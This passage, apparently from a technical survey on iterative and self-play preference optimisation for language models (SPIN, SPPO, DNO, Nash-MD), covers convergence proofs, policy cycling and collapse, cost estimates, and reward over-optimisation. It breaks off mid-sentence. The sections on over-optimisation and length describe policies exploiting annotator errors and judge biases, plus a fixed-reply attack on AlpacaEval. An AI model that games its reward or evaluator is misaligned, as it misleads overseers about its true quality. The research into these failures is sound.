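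$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}},\;y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of demonstrations. This is the DPO loss with the previous model as the reference. In game terms, the new model tries to tell demonstrations from its opponent's answers, and the opponent tries to make them indistinguishable. The new model then becomes the opponent for the next round.

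Training stops improving the model once it matches the demonstrations. Both responses in a pair then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. If the new policy gives a pair a margin of 1, the loss is 0.313 in one order and 1.313 in the other, an average of 0.813. A margin of zero gives 0.693, the lowest possible average, and the current model already has a margin of zero on every pair. SFT has the same optimum, so SPIN can bring the model closer to the demonstrations, but its objective doesn't reward going beyond them.

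This argument shows where training can stop, but not that it gets there. Chen and colleagues prove that a round trained to its exact optimum gives

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$, one round trained to its optimum would be enough. At $\beta=0.1$, the value used in SPIN's first three rounds, such a round would overshoot badly. If a response has probability 0.6 in the demonstrations and 0.5 under the model, the next model would give it 0.98. SPIN therefore relies on ending each round well before the optimum.

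The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT. The scores come from benchmarks with fixed answers, so they do not depend on a model judge.

| Model | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 |
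| SPIN, round 3 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO on 62,000 labelled pairs | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 |

SPIN outperformed offline DPO in its second round without using preference labels. But it still relied on a stronger model, because its demonstrations were dialogues written by OpenAI models. Running DPO on the labelled pairs after SPIN raised the average to 64.1, so the labels still helped.

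Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching its limit. However, they also cut the learning rate to a fifth before round three and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 before round four, both of which make the model change less. Training longer in round one did not match the results of round two, which suggests that updating the opponent helps, though round two also had twice as many pairs.

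### Why cyclic preferences lead to a game

A model can do better than its demonstrations only if annotators can prefer its answers to the demonstrated ones. But annotators' pooled preferences may be cyclic, even if each person's are consistent, and then no reward function can rank the responses correctly. For example, if three people rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

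Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward ranks A first, because A wins most often overall. If the KL penalty is weak, the trained policy nearly always gives A, and a rival that always gives C beats it about 60% of the time. A policy that always gives B or always gives C also loses to some rival most of the time.

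A mixture avoids this problem. If a policy gives A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7, each of the three responses beats it exactly half the time, so no rival can do better than 50%. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, which in this setting means a policy $\pi^*$ with

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

where $P(\pi^*\succ\pi)$ is the chance that the annotator prefers a response from $\pi^*$ to one from $\pi$. Such a policy always exists when the number of responses is finite. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the policy that always gives the response with the highest reward is an equilibrium. The game therefore extends reward maximisation to preferences that have no reward.

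Both players face the same choices and the same annotator, so one model can play both sides. Let $w_t(x,y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats a response sampled from the current policy. The basic self-play update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{w_t(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This has the same form as iterative DPO with a refreshed reference, but the reward is now a win rate that changes with the policy. In the example, when the policy gives all three responses equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, so the update favours A. Once the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, A's win rate is 53% and C's is 56%, so the update starts to favour C, whereas a fixed reward would keep favouring A.

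### SPPO: fitting each response to its win rate

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn this update into a squared loss. Taking logarithms of the update gives a target for each response's log ratio, but the target includes the normalising constant. Unlike DPO, which cancels this constant, SPPO replaces its logarithm with $1/(2\beta)$, which leaves

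$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\hat w_t(x,y)-\frac12\Big)\right)^2\right]$$

The loss raises the probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers the probability of those that win fewer. DPO can widen the margin between two responses while both lose probability, and this loss discourages that by giving each response its own target.

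The estimate $\hat w_t$ replaces the binary label. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them in pairs. If a response beats the other four with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its estimated win rate is 0.7, the average of those four values and a 0.5 probability of beating itself. To match earlier work on iterative DPO, Wu and colleagues train only on the responses that PairRM scores highest and lowest.

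Their experiments use the equivalent of $\beta=0.001$, so a win rate of 0.7 sets a target log ratio of 200. The log-probability of a 300-token response averaging −0.5 per token could rise by at most 150, even if the policy became certain to give that response. The target therefore sets the direction and relative strength of the update, while the amount of training determines how far the policy moves. Early in a round, each response's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\hat w_t-\tfrac12$, much like a GRPO advantage with a fixed baseline.

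The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's responses against its own. All three methods used PairRM for labelling and a new set of about 20,000 prompts in each round.

| Round | SPPO | Iterative DPO | Iterative IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 24.2% | 21.1% |
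| 3 | 28.5% | 22.3% | 20.1% |

Three rounds of SPPO also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's margins (how far the win rates are from one half) are poorly calibrated, and adjusts them according to how similar the two responses are in meaning.

### DNO: soft labels in theory, DPO in practice

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, aims for the same update but keeps a pairwise loss. For two responses, let $\Delta_t = w_t(x,y_1)-w_t(x,y_2)$ be the difference in their win rates and $\Delta_\theta$ the difference in their implicit rewards, with $\pi_t$ as the reference. The loss is

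$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta_t)\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta) + \sigma(-\Delta_t)\log\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\big]$$

This is the DPO loss with a soft label. If the win rates are 0.9 and 0.2, the label is $\sigma(0.7)$, or about 67%. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the label cannot exceed 73%, which keeps the policy's learned preferences finite.

Estimating win rates against the whole policy is expensive, so the practical version simplifies this considerably. Each round goes as follows:

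1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a stronger teacher model writes one.
2. An annotator scores them all.
3. Only pairs with a large difference in score go into the training set, along with some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, with $\pi_t$ as the reference.

Step 4 treats each label as certain, which follows from the DNO loss only if the win rates are first scaled up. The practical algorithm is therefore iterative DPO with a teacher's answers among the candidates. With GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and annotator, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Orca model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 7% to 33%. GPT-4 Turbo is also the usual judge on that benchmark.

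Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, using GPT-4o as the teacher, annotator, judge and opponent. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3% and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 6.8% to 18.4%. When a larger open model from the same family replaced GPT-4o as annotator, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%.

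These gains are probably inflated, and a high win rate need not mean better answers. Tsai and colleagues cite research showing that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a closely related model. They also cite an attack in which a model that always gave the same carefully designed reply scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

In the ablations, removing the teacher's responses, removing the old pairs, or keeping only pairs that the teacher won each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. The last change resembles SPIN's rule that the demonstration always wins, so it helps to let the model's own answer win when it is better. By contrast, varying the number of samples per prompt between one and seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points. A single sample gives very little information about win rates against the policy, so the gains seem to come more from the choice of pairs than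 from the game. Each result comes from a single run.

### What the proofs cover

| Method | Game | Proved result |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | no KL penalty | the average policy approaches the equilibrium |
| DNO | no KL penalty | the average policy approaches the equilibrium, and each exact round beats the previous policy |
| Nash-MD | KL penalty on both players | the last policy approaches the regularised equilibrium |

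The average policy is a mixture that picks one of the $T$ saved models at random to answer each prompt. For SPPO, the amount by which a rival policy can exploit this mixture falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The step size in the proof, $1/\beta$, also shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, but the experiments use three rounds with a step size of 1,000.

The experiments also evaluate a single checkpoint from the final round, not the average policy, and the average can approach an equilibrium while the individual policies keep circling it. DNO's guarantee of improvement does not rule this out, because when preferences are cyclic, each policy can beat the previous one without making progress. If A beats B, C beats A and B beats C, training could move from B to A to C and back to B, with the new policy winning every time.

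The proofs also assume that the network can represent each update exactly. DNO's theorem allows for errors from limited data, but its bound is useful only when the data have good coverage. Tsai and colleagues point out that these guarantees do not apply to the practical version of DNO, which uses filtered pairs and model-generated scores.

### Mixing in the reference model: Nash-MD and IPO-MD

Nash-MD, a method from Munos and colleagues that Rosset and colleagues describe, gets a guarantee for the last policy by changing the game. Each player pays a penalty of $\tau$ times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model. Before each update, Nash-MD forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

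$$\tilde\pi_t \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\,1-a}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,a}, \qquad a=\frac{\tau}{\beta}$$

and then computes

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t\,\exp\left(\frac{\tilde w_t}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\tilde w_t$ is each response's win rate against the mixture. The mixture is therefore both the opponent and the starting point for the next policy. If the current policy prefers one response to another by odds of 9 to 1 and the reference has no preference, the odds under an equal mixture are 3 to 1.

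Mixing gradually reduces the influence of old opponents on the policy. In the basic self-play update, a win rate from the first round affects the policy's log-odds as strongly as one from the latest round. In Nash-MD, a win rate from $n$ rounds ago keeps only $(1-a)^n$ of its influence, or 35% after ten rounds with $a=0.1$. If the win rates stopped changing, the Nash-MD policy would settle at one proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\tilde w/\tau)$, whereas the basic update would keep moving the policy away from the reference model. However, the regularised equilibrium is guaranteed not to lose only against opponents subject to the same penalty for leaving the reference model.

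*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* applies this idea to the IPO loss. Wu and colleagues explain that repeating IPO on the policy's own responses, instead of against its usual fixed opponent, amounts to searching for the equilibrium. IPO-MD samples those responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, like Nash-MD's, where $a$ is the reference model's weight, from 0 to 1. Intermediate values make the training data change more slowly than the policy, which should reduce circling.

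Normalising the mixture over every possible text is infeasible, so in practice Nash-MD mixes the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates the formula. Its proof also covers policies with a separate probability for every response, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over to gradient steps on the IPO loss in a neural network.

### Is a Bradley–Terry reward good enough?

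The psychologist Amos Tversky observed cycles in human preferences in experiments published in 1969. Tsai and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that cycles are likely under one probabilistic model of preferences. But neither finding measures how often cycles occur among a language model's responses. Wu and colleagues add that models trained to compare two responses directly can predict preferences more accurately than Bradley–Terry rewards. This is only indirect evidence of cycles, since seeing both responses at once may simply make them easier to judge.

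The frequency of cycles is also an imperfect guide to whether the game matters. A cycle among poor responses is harmless if some other response beats them all, and a Bradley–Terry reward can pick the wrong response even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks B first, even though A beats B.

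Iterative DPO can correct this mistake. With enough labels and a flexible enough policy, the reward that best fits pairs sampled from the current policy ranks responses by their win rates against that policy. In this example, A ranks first once the policy produces C less than one-ninth of the time. In the cyclic example, the fitted reward would likewise switch from ranking A first to ranking C first as A became common. Iterative DPO with a refreshed reference therefore moves the policy in much the same direction as the self-play update, even though its derivation assumes a fixed reward.

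SPPO's six-point lead over iterative DPO in the third round thus needs another explanation, and a weak baseline explains part of it. A public model from the company Snorkel, trained with three rounds of iterative DPO using the same starting model, prompts and annotator, scored 26.4%, about 2 points below SPPO. On MT-Bench, SPPO scored 7.59 and Snorkel's model 7.58. SPPO preserved maths ability better, scoring 42.7% on GSM8K, compared with 36.8% for Snorkel's model and 41.9% for the starting model.

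IPO also drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, yet it finished below DPO when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. With PairRM as the judge, both IPO and SPPO beat DPO in every round, and IPO beat SPPO in the last round. PairRM defines the game in these experiments, so the game-based methods did outperform DPO at the objective they were trained on. However, Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers, since the IPO model's average response grew from 1,676 to 2,760 characters.

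SPPO also performed well when its win rates came from only two responses. Two responses cannot form a preference cycle, although PairRM still used all five responses to choose the two. SPPO's advantage may therefore come mostly from giving each response its own target. Tsai and colleagues could not provide an independent comparison because their SPPO and online DPO runs, which had little tuning, both scored below the base model. They draw no conclusions about either method.

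If the Bradley–Terry assumption does hold, giving it up weakens the theoretical convergence guarantee. SPPO's guarantee improves only as $1/\sqrt T$, far more slowly than the exponential convergence that Kim and colleagues prove for on-policy DPO.

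## How repeated training goes wrong

Kim and colleagues' fast convergence result depends on Bradley–Terry preferences, accurate labels and a fixed reference model. Practical systems often lack at least one of these, and repeated training can make the consequences worse. In offline DPO, a flaw in the trained policy cannot affect the data, but in iterative and online DPO, each policy generates the responses for the next update. The policy often becomes the next reference model too, so its flaws can affect later training and grow.

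### A formula for the feedback loop

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this loop with IPO, because the optimum of each round has a simple formula. For a prompt with a finite list of responses, it is

$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref},i}\,\exp\big(\beta\,(P\mu)_i\big), \qquad (P\mu)_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that response $i$ beats response $j$, and $\mu$ is the distribution the compared responses are drawn from. This makes $(P\mu)_i$ response $i$'s win rate against a response sampled from $\mu$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the usual DPO coefficient, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker KL penalty.

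Chen and colleagues vary two settings from round to round:

$$\mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0, \qquad \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

A fraction $\lambda$ of the responses come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how far the reference is updated toward the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a copy of the current policy.

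They prove that the process converges to a single policy, whatever the starting point, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2 < 1$$

where the norm measures how far the preferences are from being even. A fully refreshed reference never satisfies this condition. Even with a fixed reference, the guarantee can be very demanding, because the norm can grow in proportion to the number of responses. With 1,000 responses and fully on-policy sampling, the worst case requires an ordinary coefficient of about 250, while many experiments use 0.1. Training may still converge outside the guaranteed range.

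### Circling under cyclic preferences

Suppose response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each 90% of the time. The balanced policy, which gives each response a third of the time, is the Nash equilibrium. Suppose training starts from a policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with $\beta=2$ and the current policy as both the sampler and the reference.

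Response 1's win rate is $0.5\times0.5+0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.2=0.54$. The other two have win rates of 0.38 and 0.58. The update multiplies the three probabilities by $e^{1.08}$, $e^{0.76}$ and $e^{1.16}$, which gives 1.472, 0.641 and 0.638. Dividing these by their sum gives the new probabilities, (0.535, 0.233, 0.232). The table continues the calculation, and its last column is the KL divergence of the balanced policy from the current one, which is zero when the two policies match.

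| Round | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.180 | 0.291 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.147 | 0.378 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.386 | 0.133 | 0.481 | 0.136 |
| 6 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.631 | 0.183 |
| 8 | 0.095 | 0.344 | 0.562 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.617 | 0.307 | 0.317 |
| 12 | 0.137 | 0.750 | 0.113 | 0.386 |
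| 15 | 0.523 | 0.443 | 0.034 | 0.520 |

As one response becomes common, the response that beats it becomes more likely. The most common response changes from response 1 to response 3, then to response 2 and back to response 1. The KL divergence rises in every round, so the policy spirals outwards. By round 15 it gives response 1 most often again but hardly ever gives response 3, which beats response 1 90% of the time.

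Every policy in this sequence wins more than half its comparisons with the previous one, yet the policy after round 12 loses to the starting policy 58% of the time. Comparing each new policy with several older ones, rather than just the previous one, would reveal this cycling.

For a three-response cycle in which each winner has probability $\tfrac12+a$, with a balanced initial reference and fixed source, Chen and colleagues prove that the balanced point is unstable if

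$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

In the example, $a=0.4$ and the left side is 1.21. Its square root, 1.10, is the factor by which a small deviation from balance grows each round. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.8 reduces the left side to 0.85, and the policy then spirals inwards from the same starting point. Taking some responses from a fixed source or strengthening the KL penalty also helps.

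A fixed reference alone does not prevent circling. With $\alpha=0$ and on-policy sampling, this cycle is still unstable for IPO when the ordinary coefficient is below about 0.23. Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to DPO, where the second term of the condition is 16 times larger and the threshold rises to about 0.92. Near an even preference, the sigmoid has a slope of 1/4, so DPO fits a reward gap four times the difference in win rate. By this formula, DPO with a coefficient of 0.1, a common value, should oscillate under strong cycles, though training rounds in practice usually stop well short of the optimum that the formula assumes.

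### Collapse onto a few responses

Consistent preferences cause a different problem. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy eventually gives only the top-ranked response if preferences are strongly transitive, the ranking has no exact ties, and the reference is fully refreshed. Preferences are strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that each one beats those further below it at least as often as those just below it. Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition.

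A partial refresh avoids complete collapse but can come close to it. Suppose one of two responses wins 75% of comparisons, the original reference gives both equal probability, and $\beta=2$. Each round keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the better response's previous log-odds and adds 0.5, so its log-odds approach $0.5/(1-\alpha)$. The better response ends with a probability of 62% at $\alpha=0$, 73% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=0.9$. An $\alpha$ of 0.9 therefore weakens the KL penalty tenfold in the long run.

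Chen and colleagues cite Trust Region DPO as an example of a partly refreshed reference model. However, that model keeps drifting from the original reference, so the method lacks the protection that an $\alpha$ below 1 gives.

On-policy sampling can add to the concentration. For example, two good responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 1 and 0 win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time against a poor response with a reward of −5, so IPO barely separates them when most sampled responses are poor. Against an equal mixture of the two good responses, they win 62% and 38% of the time. IPO therefore pushes the best responses further apart as the sampler improves. DPO avoids this effect if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, and Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which DPO's optimum does not depend on the sampler.

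Concentrating on the best response is fine if only reward matters, but in the two-response example, a quarter of the judgements favour the response that the policy stops giving. The sampled pairs also become nearly identical, so the policy has little to learn from in later rounds. The warning signs are falling entropy and a growing share of near-duplicate samples. Lanchantin and colleagues tried an entropy bonus, but it did not reliably fix the problem.

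Chen and colleagues tested their theory in simulations built from HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses rated on five qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity. They took four responses to each prompt and compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality. This gave 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 rounds, a higher $\alpha$ or $\beta\lambda$ generally led to larger oscillations in the cyclic sets and lower entropy in the transitive ones.

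These simulations support the mathematics but did not involve training a language model. They also provide little evidence of how common cycles are. Judging each pair of responses by a different quality can create a cycle even when each quality ranks the responses consistently.

### Over-optimising the annotator

Circling and collapse can happen even with a perfect annotator. An imperfect one adds the risk of over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the annotator's errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the learned reward usually keeps rising, while human-judged quality improves at first and then often declines.

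Measuring overoptimization with human labels is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the data used to train a proxy reward model, the policy trains against the proxy, and the gold model's scores stand in for true quality.

Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar decline in DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation at seven values of $\beta$, with GPT-4 as judge. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. With weak penalties, they usually peaked within the first quarter of the data. A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also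 fitted these win rates:

$$d\,(a-b\ln d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the cycle margin above. IPO and the larger models suffered less. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy had much relationship with the win rate, so ordinary training curves would not have revealed the decline.

Repeated labelling might correct the annotator's errors, or the policy might find new ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this by training a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. A much smaller reward model trained on those labels, and the policy then trained against it.

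The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, but most setups improved little after the third round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. A sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the same number of labels from the newest round, so pooling probably helps mostly because it provides more labels. Averaging the old reward models' weights or combining their scores brought no clear gain with 70-million-parameter reward models, but combining scores worked much better with 160-million-parameter models.

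Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most robust choice of starting point. Runs that continued from the previous policy over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. Starting from a point between the previous policy and that policy's own starting point improved the average score, but did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

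The encouraging part of this result depends on new gold labels in every round. Many iterative DPO recipes keep the same reward model throughout, so nothing corrects its errors. D2PO, which keeps updating its reward model, is closer to Wolf's setup. The case for restarting from the SFT model is weaker when the annotator is hard to exploit. Iterative RPO, for instance, used a program to check answers and kept improving while continuing from the last checkpoint.

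The clearest sign of over-optimisation is an annotator's score that rises while fresh human labels or an independent judge show no improvement. Average scores can hide over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round.

### Responses that keep getting longer

Excessive length is the easiest form of over-optimisation to see. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenChat model for three rounds. Ordinary iterative DPO made its responses nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, with repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning.

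Their remedy adds the difference in length to the margin in the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\gamma\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

With $\gamma=0.02$ per token, if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1 and the sigmoid weight in the gradient starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73, so pairs won by the shorter response have more influence. At the optimum, this is equivalent to subtracting 0.02 from the reward for every token. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already derived a similar term for offline DPO.

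The table compares the results. The first round used existing responses and no penalty.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| Offline DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

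Iterative DPO's two AlpacaEval scores differ by 12 points, which suggests that length accounts for part of its apparent success. With the penalty, the gap disappeared, and responses stayed about as long as GPT-4's in all three rounds. The penalised model also scored higher than ordinary iterative DPO on the other two benchmarks, though offline DPO still had the highest Arena-Hard score.

The penalised model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. Shorter reasoning may be the cause, since the drop began when the penalty was introduced. Training on chat preferences could also have caused it, and the comparison can't rule this out because it has no GSM8K score for iterative DPO without the penalty.

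A length penalty leaves other errors for the policy to exploit. Even with the penalty, win rates rose and then fell in Rafailov and colleagues' offline experiments, and the penalised model did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL divergence. In an online maths run that is collapsing to very short answers, penalising length would worsen the collapse.

### Forgetting earlier tasks

When the prompts or standards change between rounds, new training can erase earlier skills. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, for example, chat training erased maths ability. Retesting earlier skills after every round reveals the loss.

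In *Online DPO*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a method for adapting to changing data. Here "online" means that preference pairs from existing datasets arrive in a stream, not that they are sampled from the current policy.

Their method, OFS-DPO, trains two sets of low-rank adapters on the same frozen model. The fast module $F$ and slow module $S$ learn at different speeds and minimise

$$\mathcal L_F=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_F;\pi_{\text{ref}})+c\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_F;\pi_S)$$

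$$\mathcal L_S=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_S;\pi_{\text{ref}})-c\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_F;\pi_S)$$

where the second model in each bracket serves as the reference. The term with coefficient $c$ pushes the fast module to rank pairs by a wider margin than the slow one. Its opposite sign in the second loss pushes the slow module to catch up. At regular intervals, the modules swap roles if the slow one has the lower ordinary DPO loss.

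The slow module acts as a second reference model that follows the policy. Ordinary DPO updates shrink as the margin over the fixed reference grows, but the chasing term stays strong as long as the modules are close. This helps the policy respond to new pairs, but it also weakens the constraint that keeps the policy near the original model, much as refreshing the reference does.

With GPT-4 as judge and the smaller of two adapter sizes, OFS-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO on controlled sentiment (56.8% against 48.8%), summarisation (22.3% against 19.4%) and dialogue (23.1% against 19.2%). The summarisation gain is smaller than OFS-DPO's standard deviation over five trials. The theoretical argument is weaker than the results, because it reduces only a lower bound on regret (the excess loss compared with the best fixed model), which does not show that regret itself is smaller.

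COFS-DPO extends OFS-DPO to address forgetting, which OFS-DPO does not address directly. It trains a fast module for each of two tasks, keeps a few hundred examples from the tasks, and searches for the weighted sum of the modules that works best on those examples. Qi and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts about relationships, followed by posts on other topics. With Llama 3 8B and the smaller adapters, the first-task score given by a preference model rose from 5.87 to 7.29 after the second task.

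However, ordinary DPO did not forget the first task either (its score went from 5.81 to 5.82), probably because the two tasks are so similar. The preference model scored COFS-DPO's summaries higher, but this test gives no evidence that COFS-DPO prevents forgetting. The evidence for mixing old and new prompts is stronger, since mixed batches preserved most of the maths gain in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

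## When offline data is enough

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 27 points on AlpacaEval in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, so the choice to stay offline needs a reason. The usual reason is lower cost, but a fixed dataset is also easier to inspect, share and reuse after a failed run.

### What each regime costs

| Regime | New responses and labels | Models in memory while training | Engineering |
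|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, existing pairs | none | policy | one training job |
| Offline, pairs from the SFT model | once | policy | generate, label, train |
| Iterative | every round | policy | the same three jobs, repeated |
| Online | every step | policy, reference, annotator and often a separate generator | all jobs running together |

In the first three regimes, the reference model's log-probabilities can be computed in advance, so only the policy has to stay in memory. This isn't possible in an online run, so the reference model has to stay in memory too. With the Adam optimiser in a common mixed-precision set-up, training an 8-billion-parameter policy takes about 128 GB before counting activations, and each extra frozen model of that size adds about 16 GB.

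The computation is easy to estimate. A model with $P$ parameters uses about $2P$ operations per token to read or write text and about $6P$ to train on it. Suppose every response has $L$ tokens, the reward model is as large as the policy, and prompts are short enough to ignore. Training on one pair then costs $16PL$, including the reference model's pass over both responses. Generating and scoring $n$ responses costs another $4nPL$. Compared with training on existing pairs, the cost per prompt rises by a factor of

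$$\frac{16PL+4nPL}{16PL} = 1+\frac{n}{4}$$

The table applies this to an 8-billion-parameter model, 60,000 prompts, 500-token responses and one pair per prompt in each round. Costs are in exaFLOPs.

| Plan | Generation | Labelling | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One offline pass over existing pairs | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Three rounds of 20,000 prompts, eight samples each | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 11.5 |
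| Three rounds of all 60,000 prompts, eight samples each | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 34.6 |

So the number of rounds matters less than whether each round reuses all the prompts. These figures understate the hardware time the iterative plans need, because a model generates one token at a time and uses the hardware less efficiently than in training. If generation runs at a quarter of training's efficiency, the second plan takes six times as much hardware time as the offline pass instead of three. Selecting prompts before generating, as DOTA does, reduces that time.

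If humans label the responses, the second plan would need at least 600,000 judgements, because finding the best and worst of eight responses takes at least ten pairwise comparisons. Labelling two responses per prompt would need 60,000 judgements, and reusing a public dataset would need no new ones.

### DP3O: a reward model without new responses

Iterative DPO usually adds two things to offline DPO: fresh responses and a separate reward model. Zhang and colleagues (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, not the groups behind SELM and DOTA) try to keep the reward model and drop the fresh responses. Their method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), has three steps:

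1. Train an ordinary reward model on the stored pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy.
2. Use it to estimate $\hat p$, the probability that the chosen response in each pair really is better.
3. Train the policy on the same pairs, with a soft label that mixes this estimate with the original label.

If $m_\theta$ is the difference between the policy's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss for one pair is

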